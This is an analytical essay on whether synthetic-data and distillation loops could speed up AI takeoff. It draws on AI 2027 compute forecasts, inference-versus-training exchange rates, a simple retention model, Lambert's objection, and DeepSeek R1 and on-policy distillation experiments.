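*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a takeoff led by a fictional AI company. One of its supplements gives data generation a large share of the company's chips. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, divides the leading company's compute between its main uses:

| Use of compute | 2024 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
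|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data generation | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 20% | 13% |

By the end of 2027 the company uses more compute to generate training data than to train on it, and almost four times as much as it uses to run its AI researchers. Its total compute grows from the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to 15 million, so the compute used for data generation rises from about 50,000 chips to 3.3 million.

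Dean also estimates how much data the 2024 share could have produced. OpenAI might have generated 500 trillion tokens with GPT-4o, using search and grading to keep about one in 16, and another 5 trillion with a larger model called Orion, without filtering. This would leave about 35 trillion tokens, perhaps for training o1 and o3. He calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and the numbers are based on little public information.

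The scenario's takeoff calculation does not use these shares. For each step between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, then shortened that time based on how much they thought AI would speed up research. If Dean had given data generation 40% of the chips instead of about 20%, the calculated dates would have been the same. The forecast assigns a large share of compute to synthetic data but does not specify how much progress results from it.

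### Updates in 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since December 2025. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

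The August update also changed the takeoff model so that software improvements take effect only after the company trains a new AI model with them, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. This delay also applies to the data loop, because better solutions help only after a student model has trained on them. None of the modelling changes listed in the update concerns data.

The November update used METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace to estimate AI's contribution to progress. The measured rate on a set of benchmarks was about 1.9 times the earlier one. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, it alone would be speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026.

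Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model and its ranges of settings, and used only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. Data therefore remains proportional to algorithms in this forecast. They also looked for changes that might explain why the model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusions.

The filtered simulations give a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Keeping only those that also show a speed-up of just 1.2-fold in May 2026 gives a later date. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, while extending staff reports of their own productivity gains gives mid-2028. Weighing this evidence, the forecasters consider 2027 the likely year for the Superhuman AI Researcher and give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

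Filtering makes the proportionality assumption more important. In this model, AI speeds up progress by doing research, so the simulations that survive filtering are those in which AI is already very useful for research. If part of the speed-up came from another source, filtering favours the wrong settings, which introduces an error into the forecast.

On a general index of AI capabilities, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's speed-up was the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving later. In that case, much of the speed-up would come from training on a model's own successful reasoning, and it might not grow as AI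 takes over more research.

According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two forecasts, METR examined whether changes in training compute, hiring, data and algorithms could explain the acceleration, and concluded that faster growth in training compute could not. It also thought causes other than AI probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. The public version of its report leaves out the estimates of algorithmic progress and key research inputs because Anthropic feared they would help competitors. Outside forecasters therefore cannot check how much of the gain came from data.

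The assumption about data may matter even more after AI research is automated. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that the AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect a slower takeoff often dispute this, because progress in other fields may depend on collecting data there. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. METR's findings cannot settle the question because they concern how fast AI is automating AI research.

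## Converting inference compute into training data in the equations

To include the data loop as a separate term in a takeoff model, a forecaster has to express it in effective compute, the unit the takeoff model already uses. This requires an exchange rate, the amount of extra training compute that would help as much as a given amount of extra inference. It also requires an estimate of how much of the gain from inference the student retains, because only that part improves the student itself.

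### What ten times the inference is worth

Jones (2021) trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on boards of different sizes and compared how well they played with different amounts of search. A program with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. A factor of fifteen is 1.18 orders of magnitude, so one order of magnitude of search had about the same effect as 0.85 orders of magnitude of training compute (1 ÷ 1.18).

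In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied five techniques for trading between training and inference compute, including tree search, chain of thought and sampling many answers to pick the best. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives their rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of either kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Where a program can check answers with little compute, they thought a developer could usefully spend six extra orders of magnitude on inference to save three on training. This is a worse rate, with only 0.5 orders of magnitude of training compute saved for each one added to inference, but it holds over a much longer range.

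Toby Ord drew on both results for the rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, using 10 times the inference has about the same effect as using 5 times the pretraining (10^0.7 ≈ 5), and using 100 times the inference has about the same effect as using 25 times the pretraining. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual calculations) and given 10,000 times the usual inference might perform like a model trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP.

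Jones, Villalobos and Atkinson worked before reasoning models existed, but newer data gives similar rates. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the best models at each level of training compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70%, while those trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts this gap at 1.4 orders of magnitude, a rate of 0.71, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which makes the rate 0.86. Some of the gap probably reflects better training methods, since models with more training compute also tend to be newer.

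The rate varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI released its open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests AI agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more.

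Extra inference also stops helping at some point. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off for models from every half-year of releases, although the number of tokens a model can use before this happens has generally grown. The slope before the plateau shows no consistent trend. Epoch AI likewise expects the trade between training and inference to work only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. A rate of 0.7 is therefore reasonable for a hundredfold increase in inference, but much more doubtful for a millionfold one.

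### Reinforcement learning scales worse

These rates apply to inference that users run on every question, whereas in the data loop the developer runs inference once, during training. Reinforcement learning is the closest measured equivalent, because the model has to generate many attempts before training can use any of them.

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimates the returns to reinforcement learning from charts OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, using 100 times the inference compute raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore gained about half as much per order of magnitude, so matching the benefit of 100 times the inference takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning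 compute. Combined with Ord's 0.7, this makes ten times the reinforcement-learning compute worth 0.35 orders of magnitude of pretraining, or a factor of 2.2.

This poor rate mattered little at first. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute by 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord interpreted a chart from xAI as showing that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025.

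Four months later, in an online discussion (Tremlett and Ord (2026), in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*), Ord suggested that developers should divide compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference in a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2. The ratio follows from his exchange rates, in which a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about two thirds as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute about one third as much. He expected compute to drive AI progress perhaps half as strongly as before, with progress slowing a little in 2026 and more from 2027. Measured progress instead sped up in 2026, but METR found that faster growth in training compute could not explain this, so the speed-up doesn't refute his estimate of how much compute contributes to progress.

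Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the estimate because OpenAI's charts have no numbers on the horizontal axis and only a few data points, and because better algorithms can change the slope. In one comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as the scoring rule that DeepSeek used. If that carried over to the largest models, ten times the reinforcement-learning compute would be worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude, the same as ten times the inference compute. But people designed the newer method, so a forecaster would have to credit at least half of that gain to research.

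Controlled experiments agree more on the shape of the curve than on its slope. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, trained them on synthetic reasoning traces made of chess moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. Over the tested range, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the success rate by a fixed amount, which was larger for models pretrained on more games.

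The best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning also grew with the budget. For a 20-million-weight model it rose from 5% to 32%, and a fit across model sizes gives 20% to 28%. Ord's 3:1 ratio of pretraining to reinforcement learning implies 25%. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 1-billion-weight language model on mathematics, though they tested only that size.

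How long such gains continue is harder to establish. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs. One curve rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in compute, without limit, and the other levels off at a ceiling. Over those steps the two were often almost indistinguishable. When the runs were extended to nearly twice the compute, the model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the first curve, while the one trained on mathematics and coding bent towards a ceiling. A forecaster with only early data from a run therefore often cannot tell whether its gains will continue or soon stop. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses the second type of curve and found that different training methods have different ceilings.

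### A simple loop

The exchange rate makes it possible to write down a minimal data loop. The version here is an illustration with invented settings and comes from no published takeoff model:

gain per round = retention × 0.7 × log₁₀(inference multiplier)

The gain is measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, and the inference multiplier is the ratio of the amplified model's inference per answer to the student's. With a multiplier of 100 and retention of one half, the first round gains 0.5 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.7 orders of magnitude. Without amplification, the student then performs like a model with five times the pretraining compute. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, developers increased pretraining compute about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024, so one round would equal about a year of that growth.

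What happens next depends almost entirely on how retention changes:

| Assumption | Total gain after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention halves each round | 0.70 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| Retention falls by a fifth each round | 0.70 | 2.35 | 3.12 | 3.5 |
| Retention stays at one half | 0.70 | 3.50 | 7.00 | None |
| Ten times as many rounds add 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.05 | None, but 10,000 rounds give only 2.1 |

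The 1.4 in the first row equals the original model's gain from 100 times the inference (0.7 × 2). The loop in that row makes the student about as good as the first teacher and never better, so it only saves running costs. This would happen if the amplified model never improved, because the student would then close half of the remaining gap to it in each round, gaining 0.7, then 0.35, then 0.175. Shen and colleagues saw signs of this in chess. Reinforcement learning kept raising the share of puzzles that a model solved at the first attempt, but for the larger models the share solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed.

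*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) makes a similar distinction, counting a loop as compounding only if the gain per round accelerates or the trained model surpasses what the original could reach with a very large number of attempts. A loop with steady retention would pass the second test, since its student overtakes the first teacher after two rounds.

The last row applies Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning. Ten times as many rounds of equal size take ten times the compute, which adds another 0.35. Reinforcement learning is itself a data loop with hundreds of very short rounds, so this row has the most direct evidence. It may still be too pessimistic, because the curves come from runs that start from one pretrained model. A developer who adds harder problems or pretrains a new model on the accepted solutions might do better.

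Longer answers can also make retention look higher than it is. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 21% to 66% in 30 training steps and then stopped rising. By then its average answer had grown from about 3,500 tokens to 15,900, and answers kept getting longer after accuracy leveled off. Some of the accuracy gain is amplification, because the student uses more inference than the model it started from.

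Even a loop with steady retention doesn't accelerate. If each round takes three months, the loop gains 2.8 orders of magnitude every year. It accelerates only if the gain per round grows or the rounds get shorter.

Gains cannot grow for long within this equation. Retention can rise from one half to one, which doubles the gain once. Raising the multiplier from 100 to 10,000 also doubles the gain, but generating the data then takes 100 times as much compute, which soon makes rounds longer if the number of chips is fixed. Suppose training and testing a student takes *a* units of compute and generating its data takes *b* × *m*, where *m* is the multiplier. The gain per unit of compute, log(*m*) / (*a* + *bm*), is highest when generation takes up 1/ln(*m*) of the total. For a multiplier of 100 that is 22%, close to the 20–27% share for synthetic data in Dean's compute forecast, although Dean did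 not derive those shares this way.

Shorter rounds are more plausible. If each round took 80% as long as the one before, an unlimited number would fit into five times the length of the first. A developer could shorten rounds by using half of the 0.7 orders of magnitude to improve the student and half to reduce the compute it needs, so that generating the next batch takes 45% as much compute. Eventually, steps that don't get faster, such as testing a new model, would limit how short the rounds can get. Epoch AI also expects that models below a certain size will lack strong general abilities however developers distil them, and notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle.

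### What the data costs

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each weight the model uses. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. With 40 billion of these "active" weights, a typical number, each token takes about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. If a developer wants one million accepted traces of 10,000 tokens each and the verifier accepts a quarter of attempts, the model has to generate 40 billion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

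Pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per active weight per token, because training must compute how to adjust the weights as well as run the model. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, with about 15 trillion tokens, this comes to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 is the base model for DeepSeek-R1. Generating the million traces takes about a thousandth as much compute.

For comparison, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without imitating written solutions, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. This is about 40 times the compute used for the million traces, but still small next to pretraining. Producing ten trillion accepted tokens, enough for most of a new pretraining run, would take about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same acceptance rate, nearly as much as the run itself. It would require generating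 40 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the roughly 505 trillion that Dean guesses OpenAI generated in 2024.

The acceptance rate determines whether generation or training uses more compute. Training on an accepted token takes three times as much compute as generating one, so if the verifier accepts a share p of attempts, generation takes 1/(3p) times as much compute as one pass of training on the accepted attempts. The two are similar if the verifier accepts one attempt in four. If it accepts one in a hundred, which is realistic for hard problems, generation takes 33 times as much compute as training.

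The gain in this example also depends heavily on whether the student learns to answer briefly or copies the full traces. If the unamplified model answers in 400 tokens, then four attempts of 10,000 tokens per accepted trace amount to a multiplier of 100. A student that learns to answer in 400 tokens would save all the extra tokens. A student trained on the full traces saves only the failed attempts, so the multiplier in the loop equation is 4. With retention of one half, the round then gains about 0.2 orders of magnitude instead of 0.7. Training on full traces may also teach the student to reason productively at length, but the student then has to use the extra tokens on every question.

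Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, falls about 73-fold a year. The estimate is 27-fold after excluding the lowest score threshold, where the very expensive o1 distorts the trend, and weighting the others by their precision. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the loop are in place, although the data cannot show whether developers are running it.

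However, these figures are prices for a fixed level of quality. A leading developer needs traces better than its newest model can write without amplification, and the price of last year's quality is a poor guide to what those traces cost. Cheap traces of older quality are most useful to developers who are behind.

### Three ways to count the loop

A forecaster can put the loop's gains into a takeoff model as compute, as software or as a separate stock of data.

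Counting it as compute means treating the inference that generates data as a second kind of training compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simple version of the idea for deployment, in which inference compute multiplies training compute, so that doubling one and halving the other leaves performance unchanged. For the data loop, Ord's figures suggest a much weaker effect:

E = C × G^0.35 × S

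G is the compute that goes into generating and learning from the model's own attempts. Doubling it raises effective compute by 27%. If G stops growing, so does its contribution. The best way to spend C may also depend on G. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) concludes that a developer who plans to sample many answers should choose a different model size and amount of pretraining data. This applies to a model built to write training data, because it is sampled many times.

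The AI Futures Model counts the loop as software, so it leaves the equations as they are and any gains appear in S. Those gains then speed up when research effort does.

The third option is to multiply effective compute by a separate factor Q, for data:

E = C × S × Q

Q grows by the gain from each round, and the time a round takes depends on its slowest step: generating, checking or training. If the four million attempts in the cost example need checking by human specialists, and 1,000 specialists each check 20 a day, checking takes 200 days. Extra chips or better algorithms don't shorten it. Neither of the simpler treatments can represent this delay.

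As long as chips, research effort and checkable problems all keep growing as they have, the three treatments give the same forecast. They differ when one input changes, as it would if AI took over research. As an invented example, suppose that software efficiency has grown by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and so has research effort. If 0.2 of the 0.5 came from the data loop, then r, the returns to software research, is 1 when the loop counts as software and 0.6 when it doesn't. Suppose also that λ is 0.5, so that ten times the research effort speeds up research 3.2 times. The table gives the resulting growth in effective compute, in orders of magnitude per year and leaving out growth in pretraining compute:

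| Situation | Loop counted as compute | As software | As a data stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort has stayed fixed for five years; chips and data keep growing | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Research effort has just risen tenfold; chips stay fixed | 0.95 | 1.58 | 1.15 |
| Research effort has just risen tenfold; chips keep growing, but the remaining problems have no reliable verifier | 1.15 | 1.58 | 0.95 |

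With a fixed research staff, ideas get harder to find, and after five years research contributes about a quarter as much as it did at the start. A model that counts the distillation loop as software wrongly applies this slowdown to the loop too, and forecasts less than half the progress of the other two models.

After automation the error has the opposite sign. The software treatment multiplies the loop's 0.2 by 3.2 along with everything else, although nobody has added any chips. The compute treatment sets the loop's contribution to zero because G has stopped growing. The data-stock treatment keeps it at 0.2, which is right only if retention holds steady. If retention halves each round, the data-stock figure soon falls to 0.95 as well. If verifiers run out, only the data-stock treatment reflects the loss.

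Moving the loop out of S lowers r, which removes some or all of the acceleration from a forecast of a software explosion. The forecast also gains a source of progress that doesn't depend on research effort but could stop abruptly.

### Lambert's objection that losses accumulate

Nathan Lambert doubts that these loops can lead to a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that recursive self-improvement needs models that can keep improving themselves, gains that grow with each generation, and no friction that reduces those gains. He expects AI to become central to AI development, but he also expects friction to undermine all three assumptions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential. Lambert uses a strict definition, reserving "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.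 METR (2026) notes that some people apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement.

The loop equation supports his point about bigger gains, since retention cannot exceed 1 and the multiplier enters only through its logarithm. But even a loop that fails his test can gain 7 orders of magnitude in effective compute over ten rounds if retention stays steady. Ord estimates that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, so this gain would be worth three and a half such steps. The growth is linear in orders of magnitude and exponential in effective compute, which increases fivefold per round.

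Two kinds of loss have different effects in the equation. If the student keeps only half of the advantage in every round, the loop slows but never stops. A loss that builds up from one round to the next does stop it, and the total gain is then the first gain divided by the share lost per round. With a first gain of 0.7 orders of magnitude, the total is 7 orders of magnitude at a 10% loss per round, 3.5 at 20% and 1.4 at 50%. Lambert's essay doesn't estimate this share, and a forecast that includes the loop depends on it more than on anything else.

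Most of his examples concern the research loop. One is that 10,000 AI agents cannot all work usefully on one problem, because the models resemble each other and a few people still have to direct them. He cites Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that cannot run in parallel limits the speed-up. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, adding agents can make the job at most ten times as fast. Takeoff models already include a version of this limit through λ.

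The data loop is less affected, since a million copies can each work on a different mathematics problem without coordinating. Duplication does reduce the gains when many copies attempt the same problem. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% success rate per attempt has an 81% chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. But if it always solves the same tenth of problems and fails on the rest, the rate stays at 10%, and amplification adds nothing for the student to learn. Real models fall between these cases, and training each model on its predecessor's successes could push them towards the second.

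Lambert also argues that AI agents do well at improving a single number, while the hard part of post-training is improving one ability without damaging others. The same concern applies to the data loop, because Ord's 0.7 and most of the other rates come from games, mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. An order-of-magnitude gain in the loop equation is therefore a gain on tasks like these. Ord told the forum that reinforcement learning improves only skills with verifiable rewards that companies care enough to train, and that benchmarks have become less representative of everything else. A forecaster would have to multiply the gain by the share that transfers, which could be close to 1 for software engineering and close to 0 for work that nobody can check.

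His remaining friction is money, because people will keep deciding who gets the chips. This hardly matters for a million traces, which cost a thousandth as much as a pretraining run, but at ten trillion tokens the data loop would compete with a new pretraining run for the same machines.

One reader of the essay replied that newer models will write better synthetic data, and that mathematics can supply an almost unlimited amount of it. In the loop equation, better data means higher retention, and if retention starts at one half, raising it can at most double the gain. An unlimited supply of problems would keep the loop running in mathematics, but it wouldn't provide a verifier for other subjects.

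## Experiments on a single round of distillation

To measure retention, an experimenter must have one model write traces, train another on them, and test both. The most detailed public example comes from DeepSeek, which released *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

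### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning directly on this model without giving it worked solutions to imitate. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had become much longer, and words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a second look at an earlier step, were five to seven times as common. Taking the most frequent answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

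R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages, and went back to the base model twice. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are its names for the intermediate versions:

| Version | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% | 1,444 |
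| Dev1 | Base model trained on a few thousand rewritten traces | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% | 1,534 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 1,687 |
| Dev3 | Base model trained on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 1,746 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2,029 |

The step from Dev2 to Dev3 is one round of the data loop. DeepSeek trained the original base model, rather than Dev2, on about 600,000 correct traces that Dev2 had written. Another 200,000 samples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. Dev3 had not been through reinforcement learning itself, so anything it learned from Dev2 came through text.

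DeepSeek also tried something closer to AlphaGo Zero. It split answers into parts, ran a Monte Carlo tree search over them, and trained the model on the answers the search found. This didn't scale because text has far more possible continuations than a Go position, and the network meant to estimate the value of a partial answer was hard to train.

### Six smaller students and the cost of the traces

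DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to train six smaller open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It went through the data two or three times and used no reinforcement learning. The paper describes the samples as R1's, but its section on data traces the reasoning examples to Dev2, so Dev2 is the fairer comparison:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
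|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2,029 |
| Dev2, which wrote the traces | 74.0% | 95.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 1,687 |
| Llama student, 70 billion weights | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1,633 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1,691 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1,481 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1,205 |
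| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1,189 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 759 |

Mathematics transferred best. The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but scored about half as high on LiveCodeBench and much lower on science questions. The 32-billion-parameter student trailed Dev2 by 1.4 points on AIME and by 8.6 on GPQA Diamond. One likely reason is that GPQA requires scientific facts, which a smaller model has less room to store. The training data also included about 395,000 mathematics samples but only 10,000 on science.

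The students need less compute per token than their teacher, though not always much less. Compute per token depends on the number of active weights, so the 32-billion-parameter student needs about 86% as much as the teacher, although it takes up a twentieth of the memory. The 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth as much compute.

The supplement prices the work at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

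| Step | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

These figures exclude preliminary experiments on a different type of GPU and the base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Creating the data cost about 1.2 cents per sample, and the total was 0.2% of the cost of the base model. This is close to the estimate that generating a million traces takes 0.1% of pretraining compute.

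This low price depends on already having a model that can write good traces, and most of the money in this round went into producing that model. R1-Zero's training took 20 times as many GPU-hours as creating the data did, and Dev2 needed its own reinforcement learning as well.

### Reinforcement learning alone against R1's traces

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could have reached the same level without a teacher. It took Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32-billion student, and ran reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems for more than 10,000 steps:

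| Training of the 32-billion base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek's traces alone | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

A model of this size can evidently hold the skill, because it learned it from the traces, but it did not discover the skill through its own trial and error over roughly five million attempts. A larger model, with about 20 times as many weights, did. Earlier attempts to run reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights had gone worse, and the answers became longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

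On this reading, the student's improvement came from a source outside the student. That helps anyone who wants a cheap model, but it is weak evidence for a loop in which a model improves by learning from itself.

Another possibility is that the traces mostly brought out abilities the student already had. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model on only 920 traces, which they collected by having R1 answer every AIME problem from 1983 to 2023 once. They kept all the answers, including the 15% that were wrong. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.8% to 61.2%. Three models that other groups trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored between 27.3% and 50.6%.

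Nine hundred solutions cannot contain much new mathematics, so the student seems to have learned a way of working. It used words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively" about as often as R1 did, and was much more likely to abandon an approach and try another. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept the base model's tidy step-by-step style. According to Hu and colleagues, reinforcement learning adjusts what a base model already does but hardly increases behaviour that it almost never shows. When they blocked the student from using these words, its score fell only somewhat, and it expressed doubt in other ways.

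Going from 920 traces to DeepSeek's 800,000 samples added only about 11 more points on AIME 2024, although the two tests used slightly different settings. If most of the gain comes from learning to reconsider and retry, it looks like the one-time jump that Gwern Branwen described, and later rounds would need to teach something else.

Part of the gain also comes from amplification, because the student used about 14,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, compared with about 1,150 for the base model. By Toby Ord's exchange rate, using 12 times as much inference compute has the same effect as using about six times as much pretraining compute.

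Newer results weaken DeepSeek's comparison. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 32-billion-weight model trained with DAPO, a later reinforcement-learning method, averaged 93.6% across three benchmarks, while a model distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. Reinforcement learning also scored higher than distillation for models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. But another 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning averaged only 85.1%, possibly because its practice questions were too easy.

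Hu and colleagues also tested a DAPO model, which scored 10.6 points below their distilled one on AIME 2024. A difference would be harder to detect on the benchmarks in the newer comparison, where both leading models score above 90%. Still, how well a small model does without a teacher clearly depends on the training method and the choice of problems, both of which people designed. Better research on reinforcement learning may achieve some of the gains that DeepSeek's experiment credited to the larger teacher.

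### On-policy distillation

A student that trains on a fixed set of traces sees only situations its teacher got into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, its training has not prepared it for what comes next, and errors can build up over thousands of tokens. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the attempts and the teacher grade them.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a study that the AI company published in October 2025, describes the method. The student writes an answer. The teacher then processes the same text and computes, for each token, the probability that it would have given that token at that point. The token's score is:

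score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a 60% probability and the teacher would have given it 3%, the score is about −3, and training makes the student less likely to write that token there. If both gave it 90%, the score is zero. Reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for an entire attempt, whereas this method scores each token, so a 6,000-token attempt gets 6,000 scores.

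One example question asked how many ice cubes remain whole in a hot frying pan. The student, with 4 billion weights, treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher penalised the phrases that began the wrong approach, but barely penalised the final answer, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

Grading takes little compute because the teacher processes the student's text in a single pass and doesn't write anything. The student can also stop partway through an answer and still get useful scores.

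Thinking Machines tested the method on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion weights. The researchers first trained it in the ordinary way on traces for 400,000 problems, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. They then compared ways of reaching 70%:

| Method | AIME 2024 | Extra teacher compute (FLOP) | Extra student compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation, up to 2 million problems | About 70%, extrapolated | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
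| On-policy distillation, 77,000 problems | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation used about a thirtieth of the compute of ordinary distillation, or a ninth if the traces for ordinary distillation already exist. To compare it with reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines relied on figures from Qwen's developers, who had started from a similar model scoring 55.0%. They reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation.

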